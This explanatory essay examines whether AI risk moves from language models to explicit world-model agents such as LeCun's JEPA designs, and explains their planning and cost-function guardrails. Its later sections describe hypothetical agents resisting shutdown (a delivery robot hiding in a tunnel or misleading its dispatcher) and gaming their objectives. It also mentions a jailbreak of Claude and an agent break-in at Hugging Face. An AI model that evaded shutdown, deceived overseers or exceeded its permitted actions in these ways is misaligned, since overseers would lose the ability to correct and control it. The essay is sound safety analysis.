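# Would research programs that build explicit world models become the source of AI risk?

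## What is the missing-world-model objection, and what would it mean for risk to move?

The missing-world-model objection is that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot become dangerous agents because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Its most prominent advocate is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. LeCun announced his departure from Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build the component he thinks language models lack. The relocation claim is that, if the objection is right, the danger lies with AMI Labs and the other programs trying to fill that gap. This claim needs more premises than the objection does, so a person can accept the objection and reject the claim.

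### Language models, world models and planners

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, one token at a time. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code runner, to work through multi-step tasks. The model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model continues.

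A world model predicts what actions lead to. Suppose a diner wants the salt, which stands behind a full glass of wine. The diner foresees that reaching straight for the salt would knock over the glass and that reaching around it would not, and so reaches around. The diner's knowledge of what each reach would lead to is a world model. The wish for salt and a clean tablecloth is an objective, which in a machine is a formula (a "cost function") that scores predicted outcomes. A planner is the procedure that compares possible action sequences by their predicted outcomes and picks one. A world-model agent is a system that combines an explicit world model, an objective and a planner, and acts on the planner's choice.

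LeCun gave a more exact definition in a lecture in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A world model takes the current state of the world and an action that the system imagines taking, and predicts the next state. In symbols, s′ = f(s, a). A planner can look several steps ahead by feeding s′ back in with another action. Since one action can have several possible results, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) writes the environment's behavior as a probability, P(s′ | s, a). It adds that an agent usually observes only part of the state and must keep a running belief about the rest. The paper traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions there first, and to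 Richard Sutton's Dyna of 1990, a design that combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop.

The Shanghai team finds no consensus, though, on what a world model is or what it should predict. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose company World Labs makes 3D environments, divides the field into renderers that generate pixels, simulators that predict how states change, and planners that propose actions. A generative simulator, which produces video or a 3D scene in response to a user's or agent's actions, can look convincing but still be a poor basis for planning if it loses track of what is off screen.

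An explicit world model is a separate learned component that takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge of an environment held in a network that has no separate component for it. LeCun wants explicit world models, and much of the dispute is about whether implicit ones could serve the same purpose.

### One premise, two conclusions

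LeCun argues that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes him saying that he cannot imagine agentic systems without this ability, because it is "what allows us to plan." From this he concludes that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however much the industry spends on them. He also sees a safety problem. In his lecture at Brown University, he said that choosing an action without being able to predict its result "might be dangerous," and Toback (2026), in *The Agentic Surge*, quotes him calling language-model agents a "recipe for disaster."

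These conclusions have opposite implications for risk. An agent that cannot foresee the results of its actions may cause accidents, such as deleting the wrong files or paying the wrong supplier. But it could hardly carry out a long harmful plan against people who were trying to stop it, because that takes foresight. LeCun accepts both conclusions. According to The Decoder, he argued in a debate with Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown that danger arises only when systems become autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. So even if LeCun is entirely right, the objection rules out only the competent pursuit of a harmful end, and language models could still cause accidents.

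LeCun's case for the premise begins with the difference between text and the physical world. A dictionary is finite, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but no such list exists for the next frame of a video. In an interview in *AI for the Real World* with Gamble, an investor in AMI Labs, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall once the hand lets go, but not in which direction, let alone every pixel of the next image. A network that has to predict these details wastes its capacity on noise. LeCun says he spent about ten years trying this approach and failing. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of its pixels or words, so it can predict that the pen will fall without predicting the direction.

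LeCun also infers from the quantity of data that text alone will never be enough. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, for a total of around 10^14 bytes. A modern language model is trained on about the same amount of text, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. The comparison is weaker than it looks because raw bytes are a poor measure of information and, by LeCun's own account of the pen, a good model should discard much of the detail that reaches the eye.

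The argument most relevant to agents is that reasoning is a kind of search. A system with a world model can run through possible actions and compare where they lead. LeCun told Gamble that a language model just produces a token, and that having it write out its reasoning first is a very inefficient way to approximate a search. He makes an exception for computer code and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is itself the substance of the reasoning. This exception makes the objection less reassuring, because attacks on computer systems are largely a matter of code, and a language-model agent that can reason about code may not need to understand the physical world to carry them out.

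In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which challenges the claim that today's agents lack foresight. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents do not worry him. He said the agents did what people had asked of them, and the fault lay with leaky test environments and poor oversight. That may be a fair account of who was to blame, but it does not explain how agents without foresight completed the several steps that a break-in takes.

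LeCun also still maintains the capability half of the argument. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on October 29, 2026, in which they argue that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Even if they are right, this supports only part of the premise, because a model can have a better picture of the world without being able to predict what an action would do to it.

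### The same diagnosis with a different remedy

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of both language models and LeCun, also says that language models lack world models, but he means something different by the term. In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines world models as lasting, stable and updatable internal representations of the things in some part of the world. Examples include a chess program's record of which piece stands on which square and a database of people and their addresses. He suspects that a function that only predicts the next state from the current state and an action would not be enough for general intelligence, though he grants that a broad enough notion of "state" might cover his kind of model too.

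His main example is chess. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then make that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI model of the time, to play illegal moves after as few as four moves. These failures of 2025 models show that the models tracked the board unreliably, but not that they didn't track it at all.

Marcus shares LeCun's diagnosis that language models lack a world model, and he uses it to argue that they are already dangerous. He argues that a system without a stable model of the world, or even of its own conversation, cannot reliably follow its own rules. His example is Anthropic's Claude, which a researcher tricked into giving out information on sarin even though it had instructions not to help with chemical weapons. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quotes him as saying at an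 event that the problem with language models is that "you can't really align them."

Marcus and LeCun disagree more sharply about the remedy. Marcus wants "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. By Marketplace's (2025) account of his view, humans would program some of the rules of the world into them. He welcomes LeCun's interest in world models but expects the new company to fail. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he writes that JEPA is another opaque neural network that does not lend itself to reasoning. This disagreement affects where one should look for danger. LeCun expects the missing piece to come from JEPA and its relatives, but if Marcus is right, those programs will stall and the much smaller neurosymbolic field is the one to watch.

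### The relocation claim

Written out in full, the relocation claim has four premises:

1. An AI system needs an explicit world model in order to be a dangerous agent.
2. Language models lack one and will go on lacking one.
3. The programs that are now building explicit world models will succeed in supplying it.
4. The agents that result will have dangerous aims, or people will put them to dangerous uses.

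Therefore the danger lies with those programs and not with language models.

The objection consists of premises 1 and 2, which imply only that language models are safe in one respect. The case that anything else is dangerous has to rest on premises 3 and 4, and each needs its own evidence.

Premise 1 is stronger than LeCun's reasoning supports. If nobody can plan without predicting consequences, a dangerous agent must be able to predict, but that doesn't mean the prediction must happen in a separate component. Some researchers report finding implicit world models inside language models. If those are good enough, premise 1 is false even if LeCun's principle about planning is true.

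Premise 2 is both a description and a forecast. A company could attach an explicit world model to a language model, and LeCun expects language to serve as the interface to a future system that does its thinking outside language. If the laboratories that make today's language models built such a hybrid, the danger would have a new technical source but would still come from the same laboratories.

Marcus would reject premise 3 for JEPA. LeCun accepts it but expects progress to be slow. He said at Brown University that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it yet. AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to pursue that goal.

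LeCun more or less accepts the first three premises but denies the fourth. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he was already aiming for systems that can plan and are also "steerable and safe." In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that such systems would be controllable by design, whereas language models depend on fine-tuning, which is further training after the main training run. The control would come from built-in goals and guardrails, which in his proposal are extra cost terms or constraints meant to rule out harmful plans. Anyone who uses his objection to argue that AMI Labs is the real danger therefore has to disagree with him about guardrails or argue from misuse instead.

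One concern is that people could misuse explicit world models. In a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes running a predictive model in reverse, in which a chemist specifies the property a compound should have and the computer searches for interventions that would produce it. The search works equally well if someone specifies a harmful property. Other writers, including the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, focus on the aims of the agents themselves. Byrnes thinks a new paradigm is the main danger.

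The source of risk from competent, harmful agents depends on which premises hold. If all four are true, this risk moves entirely to world-model programs, and language models pose only the risk of accidents and of misuse by people who do their own planning. If premise 1 or 2 is false but 3 and 4 are true, world-model programs add a second source of risk to the one that language-model agents already pose. If language-model agents can be dangerous and either premise 3 or premise 4 is false, the risk stays with those agents. LeCun thinks that language models cannot plan and that their successors will be under control, so in his view neither poses much risk of this kind.

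### How close is a program to a dangerous agent?

Premise 3 is a matter of degree, because a model that predicts the path of a robot arm is an explicit world model and threatens nobody. We therefore need a way to measure how far a program has come. Kahn reports that at Davos, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed what AI still lacked for general intelligence: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. That list is a start, but judging danger also requires asking what a system is trying to achieve and what it can reach. Five things seem to matter most.

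The first is breadth of prediction. LeCun speaks of models that would help control a jet engine, a chemical process or a patient's blood sugar. Even an accurate model of an engine doesn't include the technician who might switch the engine off, so a planner can't use it to get around the technician. A system has to predict people and institutions to acquire money, evade an inspection or talk someone into handing over a password.

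The second is planning length. Errors accumulate as a planner looks further ahead. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only about 37% of the time. To get around this, LeCun proposes planning in layers, as a traveler to Paris decides to get to the airport before thinking about which door to walk through. A program that can plan a few seconds of arm movement is far from one that can plan in layers over weeks.

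The risk also depends on whether the system has lasting objectives. If a user sets a cost function for one task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, and it lapses when the task is done, gaining extra resources or avoiding shutdown does little to help a planner. An objective that persists across tasks may make both useful.

The fourth is learning after deployment. The Shanghai team point out that physical systems keep changing and that the rarest failures may never appear in the training data, so they want models that adapt while in use. That would make the products better, but the system in use would no longer be quite the one that was tested.

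The last is the power to act, which can come from motors, bank accounts, the ability to run code, or access to a network. A generative simulator that only outputs a scene on a screen has almost no such power until someone connects it to other systems.

A program's weakest result on these five counts is more informative than its average, because even an excellent predictor can only predict if it has no objective and no way to act. The five can also change at different speeds. Broad prediction and long plans need research that may take years or fail, while a customer can add a standing objective and a network connection in an afternoon.

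## How would an agent built around an explicit world model choose what to do?

An agent built around an explicit world model would search for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost and carry out only the beginning of it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sets out the parts such an agent would need. The paper is a proposal, not a report on a working system, and LeCun says in it that other researchers had already put forward almost all of its ideas. In a September 2026 keynote, published in Chinese in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he again urged researchers to turn to world models that predict the results of actions.

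### The parts of the agent

The perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers that represents the current state. The world model makes its predictions in the same form and fills in facts that the sensors miss. A short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states. When someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, for example, the memory has to update only its entries for the bottle and the two rooms.

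The cost module reduces a state to one number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, and the agent acts to keep that number low. It is the sum of an intrinsic cost and the output of a trainable critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here s is a state, IC(s) is its intrinsic cost and TC(s) is the critic's estimate of future costs. The designers set how intrinsic cost is calculated, and training does not change it. It measures how bad a state is at that moment, so a robot might have a high intrinsic cost in extreme heat or with a low battery. The critic learns from experience. The system retrieves an old state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that later cost from the earlier state. A robot that has just reached its charger still has a low battery, but a well-trained critic would give that state a low cost because a full battery usually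 follows.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed so that the agent's behavior cannot drift, but the paper says little about what that cost should contain. The objective is also only partly fixed, because the planner minimizes the sum of the intrinsic cost and the output of the critic, a network that keeps learning.

The actor proposes actions and sends them to the motors. In what LeCun calls Mode 1, a policy (a network that maps states to actions) produces an action without predicting what will follow, much as people act out of habit. In Mode 2, the actor uses the world model and the cost module to search for a plan. The agent has only one world model, so it can plan for only one task at a time. LeCun therefore suggests training the policy to imitate the plans that Mode 2 finds, until the agent can do the task without planning.

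The configurator prepares all the other modules for each task. It can adjust what perception picks out, change the weights of the terms in the cost, and set subgoals. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" module and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. He cautions against letting it adjust the intrinsic cost in complicated ways, because that could make the agent's basic drives and guardrails hard to control.

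### How a JEPA learns to predict

LeCun expected designing and training the world model to be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades. His solution is the JEPA, which in its general form has two encoders and a predictor. One encoder turns an observation x into a representation, and the other does the same for a later observation y. The predictor takes the representation of x and the action taken between the two observations, and predicts the representation of y. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the distance between the predicted and actual representations of y.

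Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a particularly simple version that uses the same encoder for both images. Its prediction loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

L = ‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

Enc is the encoder, Pred is the predictor and a is the action. The double bars and the square stand for the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

This loss has a perfect but useless solution. If the encoder turns every image into the same list of numbers and the predictor always outputs that list, the distance is zero for every pair of images. Researchers call this collapse. A planner using a collapsed model would predict the same outcome for every action.

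Maes and colleagues prevent collapse by adding a penalty called SIGReg. It projects the representations of many images onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder fails this test because all its values sit at a single point. The full loss is L + λ × SIGReg, where the weight λ is usually 0.1. The encoder can lower the prediction loss by dropping whatever is hard to predict, but the penalty pushes it to keep different images distinguishable.

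Other methods also prevent collapse. VICReg, which LeCun favored in 2022, requires each number in the representation to vary from image to image and penalizes overlap in the information that different numbers carry. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) makes the second encoder a slow-moving average of the first and blocks the training signal from passing through the second. This works in practice, but according to Maes and colleagues, researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why.

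Assran and colleagues also split the training into two stages. In the first, the network learned to predict the representations of hidden patches in more than a million hours of internet video. This stage involved no actions, so a planner could not yet use the network to predict what an action would do. The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, with the arm's movements as an input. This approach is attractive because ordinary video is much more plentiful than recordings of robots.

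Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps the right information. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that most existing methods check only overall statistics, such as how widely the representations spread out, and that an encoder can satisfy them while losing information about cause and effect. This affects safety as well as performance, because the cost module receives only the representation. If the encoder drops a small child at the edge of the picture, no guardrail can respond to the child.

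### Planning as a search

With a trained world model, Mode 2 becomes an algorithm:

1. The perception module encodes the present observation.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 run again until the total stops falling.
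6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, and the cycle starts again with a new observation.

Steps 2 to 5 look for the solution to a minimization problem:

ǎ₁, …, ǎₙ = arg min [C(ŝ₁) + C(ŝ₂) + … + C(ŝₙ)], where ŝ₀ = Enc(x) and ŝₜ = Pred(ŝₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The plan covers n steps. The agent is considering actions a₁ to aₙ, x is what it observes now, and ŝₜ is its prediction of the state after step t, except that ŝ₀ is the encoded present. C is the cost, and "arg min" means "the actions that make the expression in brackets as small as possible." Those actions are ǎ₁ to ǎₙ, and the agent may carry out only ǎ₁ before it plans again.

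Today's systems mostly use a simpler cost function. A person gives the system a picture of the finished task, such as a cup on a shelf, and the encoder turns it into a goal representation g. The cost is the distance between ŝₙ, the last predicted state, and g.

Assran and colleagues search with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws many action sequences at random, runs each through the predictor, and keeps those that end closest to the goal. It then draws a new batch from a distribution fitted to the ones it kept. After several rounds, the planner uses the distribution's average as its plan. A planner can also use gradient descent, because the modules in LeCun's design are differentiable. It calculates how a slight change to each action would change the cost, then adjusts all the actions to lower it. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the planner starts with 25 to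 800 random sequences and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds.

Planning by repeated improvement is slow. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboJEPA* that one plan takes thousands of runs of the predictor, and several seconds for their largest model even when several graphics processors share the work. *WARP-JEPA*, which falls somewhere between LeCun's two modes, replaces the repeated improvement with a network that proposes plans in a single pass, and then uses the world model only to pick the best one.

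Replanning after every action or two limits the damage from bad predictions, because each new observation replaces a predicted state with a real one. Control engineers have worked this way since the 1950s and call it model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the system learns the model and part of the objective. Zholus and colleagues also train the predictor on its own output, so that it learns to predict from slightly wrong starting points. Extending these training predictions from two steps to ten made their models better at planning a path around an obstacle.

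The algorithm above assumes that each action has one result. LeCun adds a latent variable to allow for several. This is an extra input that stands for whatever the agent cannot know. If a car ahead is coming to a fork, the model predicts that the car goes left for one value of the variable and right for another. The planner can minimize the average cost over the possible futures, and can also penalize plans whose cost varies widely. But two possibilities at each of 20 steps make more than a million futures, so the planner can examine only a sample. RoboJEPA leaves out the latent variable and predicts a single future.

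### Why long plans need layers

Long plans are difficult because errors accumulate and also because, as *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) points out, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 plans of 20 steps. Suppose the planner instead picks a sequence of four subgoals, with ten options for each, and then plans five steps toward each subgoal. There are 10,000 ways to pick the subgoals and 100,000 ways to try to reach each one, so even an exhaustive search would cover only 410,000 possibilities. The smaller search doesn't help if the subgoals turn out to be unreachable or to lead in the wrong direction.

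The upper layer also needs a coarser description of the world. A driver can predict the car's exact path for the next few seconds but not for the next hour, because the path depends on traffic lights and other drivers. The driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive. LeCun therefore proposed stacking JEPAs, so that an upper one takes the lower one's representations as input and predicts further ahead in less detail. The upper planner's "actions" are conditions for the lower planner to meet, such as being at the station by nine.

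Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, built a working version (*H-JEPA*, 2026). In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. The top level planned toward the final goal, and the first state it predicted became the subgoal for the middle level. The middle level set a subgoal for the bottom level in the same way, and the bottom level chose the leg movements. The robot succeeded in 73% of attempts with three levels and 18% with one. The higher levels kept the robot's position but dropped most of the detail about its legs. As a result, the score they minimized when planning tracked progress through the corridors better than a comparison that included the position of every leg.

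This partly answers the question LeCun left open about the configurator, since the subgoals come from the upper level's plan. People still choose the number of levels, how far ahead each level predicts, and the final goal.

A second environment showed a drawback. In it, a colored distractor moved through four rooms and occasionally jumped to a random place. The higher levels kept the position of the simulated agent but lost much of the information about the distractor, which was too hard to predict over longer periods. If the distractor were a pedestrian, a guardrail that used only the top level's representation would have little information about that person, and protection would have to come from the lower levels. In environments where everything moved at similar speeds, the higher levels lost little information.

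### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a town and can go through the market square, along the canal or around the ring road. Its task cost is the predicted travel time in minutes. Its guardrail adds 20 points for each predicted pass within a meter of a pedestrian. A prediction of 0.5 close passes means an average of one every two trips. The numbers are invented, but a planner would do the same calculation.

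| Route | Predicted minutes | Predicted close passes | Guardrail penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market square | 6 | 0.5 | 10 | 16 |
| Canal path | 9 | 0.1 | 2 | 11 |
| Ring road | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The robot takes the canal path, which has the best total, 11. Without the guardrail, it would cross the square, which is the fastest route. Even with the guardrail, it would cross the square if the penalty were below 7.5 points per close pass, and it would take the ring road if the penalty were above 50 points.

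Now suppose the world model learned about the square from videos of quiet days, and today is market day. It predicts 0.2 close passes there instead of 0.5. The penalty for the square falls to 4 and its total to 10, so the robot chooses the square, although its true total of 16 makes it the worst of the three. The guardrail's formula and weight are unchanged, but it fails because it scores predicted close passes, and the prediction is wrong. Any prediction below 0.25 would also have led the robot to choose the square.

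Replanning can repair some of this. Suppose the robot reaches the edge of the square after two minutes and its camera shows the crowd. Going on would take four more minutes and carry a penalty of 10, for a total of 14. Turning back would take two minutes, and the canal path would then add 11, for a total of 13. The robot turns back, so the mistake wastes four minutes. But replanning helps only if the robot discovers the error before the harm is done. If its first action had been to pull out in front of a cyclist whom the model failed to predict, a better plan afterward would have been little use.

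A search also tends to select for errors of this kind. A plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the predicted cost doesn't show which. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that looks good only because of an error. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that if the critic wrongly gives some strange plan a low cost, the search will tend to find that plan.

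### Which parts make the system an agent

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats modeling the world and selecting actions as distinct capabilities. With only its predictor running, the delivery robot can output what would happen in the square, but it stays where it is. With the cost function added, it can also rank routes that a person suggests, much like a navigation app. The system pursues a goal only when a planner generates the routes, picks the one the cost function ranks best, and sends commands to the wheels.

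The objective, not the predictor, determines what the agent pursues. If someone changed the guardrail's plus sign to a minus sign, each close pass would lower the cost by 20 points. The square would then score −4, the canal path 7 and the ring road 14, so the robot would head for the crowd. The world model and its accuracy on any test of prediction would not change. Evaluating the predictor alone therefore shows what an agent could foresee, but not what it would do.

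Turning a predictor into an agent may not take much extra work if the predictor accepts actions as an input. The search methods are decades old, and a single picture can serve as the goal. Zholus and colleagues released their trained models and the code for running them on robots. Developers can also train a Mode 1 policy to imitate the planner, and that policy can keep pursuing the planner's objective after they remove the planner and the world model.

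LeWorldModel, V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA have a predictor, a planner and a goal, but no intrinsic cost or critic. A person gives them a picture to match, and the task ends once the robot has matched it. The agent LeCun proposed in 2022 would try to keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run, whether or not anyone had given it a task.

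## Would built-in objectives and guardrails keep such an agent under control?

Built-in objectives and guardrails would keep such an agent under control only if the cost function penalized every outcome people want the agent to avoid and the world model correctly predicted which plans would lead to those outcomes. LeCun expects engineers to get both right through gradual improvement. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to write such a cost function for a very capable agent. Recent experiments also show that planners often choose plans that their world models misjudge.

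### LeCun's safety plan

LeCun calls his plan objective-driven AI. He restated it in a February 2026 reply to Yoshua Bengio, who thinks advanced AI should make predictions instead of pursuing goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the reply. LeCun wrote that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He argued that an objective-driven system would have to fulfill the goal people gave it and obey its guardrails "by construction."

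In LeCun's design, the guardrails are terms in the cost that the planner minimizes, and learning never changes them. In slides for a 2023 lecture at MIT, he applies the task cost to the last predicted state but the guardrail costs to every predicted state. A plan in which the robot hits someone therefore has a high cost even if the robot reaches its destination. A layered planner has guardrails at every level. When the world model predicts several possible outcomes, the planner can minimize the worst-case cost instead of the average.

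LeCun gave examples of guardrails in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with him, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts." According to Fortune (2025), Hinton thinks AI will eventually become power-hungry enough to threaten people, and hopes these instincts would make it protect them as a mother protects her baby. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes LeCun as responding that this was a simplified version of his own idea, which is to "hardwire the architecture" so that AI systems can only work toward the objectives people give them. According to The Decoder, the guardrails he suggested include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as "Don't run people over" and not swinging an arm near people, especially when holding a kitchen knife. The simple rules are much easier to turn into a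 formula because they depend on things a robot can estimate, such as the distance between a knife and a person, whereas no sensor measures empathy.

LeCun also argues, in a *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. In his MIT slides, he describes the fear of a robot takeover as a projection of human nature onto machines. He expects people to stay in charge of systems smarter than they are. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he compares future AI systems to research assistants and says that "we will still be their boss."

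He doesn't claim that the first designs will be perfect. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. In his slides, he proposes solving alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) through trial and error in sandboxes, or closed test environments. He sees this as similar to writing laws for people and companies, but easier, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly.

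AMI Labs uses the same language in its launch statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026). The company wrote that world models let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails." It wants to develop applications where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter," including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. The company did not specify in the statement what the guardrails would be.

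The guarantee implied by "by construction" is weaker than it sounds, because a guardrail scores only what the model predicts, as the delivery robot's mistake on market day illustrates. LeCun has described guardrails both as penalties, like that robot's, and as strict constraints. A constraint could forbid every plan with a predicted close pass, but it would still miss the passes that the model failed to predict, and on a busy day it might leave the robot with no permitted route. A Mode 1 policy, which acts out of habit, doesn't check guardrails at all. LeCun's own slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem.

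### What would go into the cost function?

LeCun's 2022 paper briefly suggests what the intrinsic cost might measure. The cost could be high when a robot is in "pain" (from excessive force, for example) or "hungry" (low on battery), and low when it encounters something new, which would make it curious. Social terms could lower the cost when people nearby are happy or praise the robot.

Byrnes argued in 2023 that the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity each reward gaining control. If people might not recharge a robot, the hunger term favors plans to sweet-talk them or to secure a charger the robot can use without permission. If people might damage the robot, the pain term favors plans that leave them unable to. If they might give it nothing new to do, the curiosity term favors plans that free it from their supervision. None of these plans requires a wish to dominate, so the problem would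 remain even if LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't create one.

Byrnes thinks removing the three terms would not be enough. An agent may need curiosity to learn, and many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, give an agent reasons to seek resources and avoid interference. Treating the robots well would not be enough either. Most people have kind motives as well as selfish ones, but someone with only selfish motives may stop cooperating once it no longer benefits them.

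Curiosity also conflicts with caution. LeCun told Manyika that when an AI system is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. This is a good way to learn, but it leads the system to act in situations that its model predicts badly, where guardrails are least reliable.

The social terms are meant to give the agent kind motives. The 2022 paper doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes sketched a method. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether people nearby feel joy, someone is praising the robot, or anyone is in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The designers would then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

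Byrnes points out that a robot might get an excellent rating by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. The training videos would contain nothing like this, so nobody could be sure how the network would rate it. The critic, which estimates future costs, has the same weakness, because it learns from past situations but has to judge plans that may lead to very different ones.

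The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for whatever gets the highest rating. Suppose the network gives very high ratings to videos with an odd texture. A robot that acted at random might never come across one, but a planner with access to video-editing software could discover how to make one. The highest-rated plan would then be to watch that video on a loop and stop anyone who might turn it off.

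A commenter objected that LeCun's cost module takes in the learned representation of the world rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the network judge new situations. But people would then have to label lists of numbers they can't interpret. The meaning of those numbers may also change as the perception module keeps learning, in which case freezing the network would not stop changes in what it rewards.

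Designers could also penalize plans that are unlike anything in the training data. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to severely limit the agent's ability to learn new things and do research, which is much of what people would want it to do.

Byrnes doesn't think the problem is impossible. Some mechanism in the human brain produces kindness, so a suitable cost function and upbringing might make an AI kind. But he wants researchers to work out both before they finish the rest of the architecture. Otherwise, they might publish a way to build capable but callous agents before anyone knows how to build friendly ones.

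### Why a delivery robot might prevent its own shutdown

Byrnes's examples illustrate instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and keep their goals unchanged. LeCun argued about it online in 2019 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can first disable the person by pressing a button. The robot's best plan is to press the button, however small the chance of a shutdown.

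In Russell's example, pressing the button carries no penalty. Suppose that preventing a shutdown does carry one for the delivery robot. Its cost function adds 10 points if the parcel doesn't arrive, and its world model predicts a 20% chance that a dispatcher will switch it off by radio on the way. Staying within radio range therefore has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Driving through a tunnel that blocks the signal would prevent a shutdown and add 0.5 points for the extra travel time. The planner picks the tunnel because 0.5 is less than 2. A guardrail can change that choice only if it identifies the tunnel plan as a way to prevent a shutdown and penalizes it by more than 1.5 points.

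In general, the planner will prefer to prevent a shutdown whenever

k + g < p × F

Here k is the number of points lost by preventing the shutdown, g is the guardrail's penalty for doing so, p is the predicted chance of a shutdown and F is the number of points lost by failing the task. If p were 4%, the expected loss from complying would be only 0.4 points, and the robot would stay within radio range even without a guardrail. If instead F were 1,000 points, the penalty would have to exceed 199.5 points to keep it there.

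LeCun replied to Russell that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, and that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguard terms. He compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. The numbers for this robot support his claim about the strength of the drive. Preventing a shutdown can save it at most 2 points, so a penalty of 50 for doing so would be ample.

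It is hard to apply the penalty to the right plans. A rule against touching the off switch doesn't cover the tunnel. If the designers add a rule about tunnels, the robot might drive behind a building that blocks the signal, or tell the dispatcher that the parcel contains urgent medicine. The planner can use any method that the guardrail misses and that lowers its score by less than 2 points. But a rule against everything that makes a shutdown less likely would be too broad, because it would also forbid careful driving.

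The designers could instead waive the 10 points whenever a person switches the robot off. That would remove the reason to avoid a shutdown but create a reason to seek one. If the dispatcher switched the robot off at the start, its total penalty would be zero, whereas a completed trip adds several points for travel time. The planner would therefore favor plans that provoke the dispatcher into switching it off.

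LeCun also pointed out that a robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has brought the coffee. But the agent in his 2022 paper has a lasting objective and will always need to recharge its battery.

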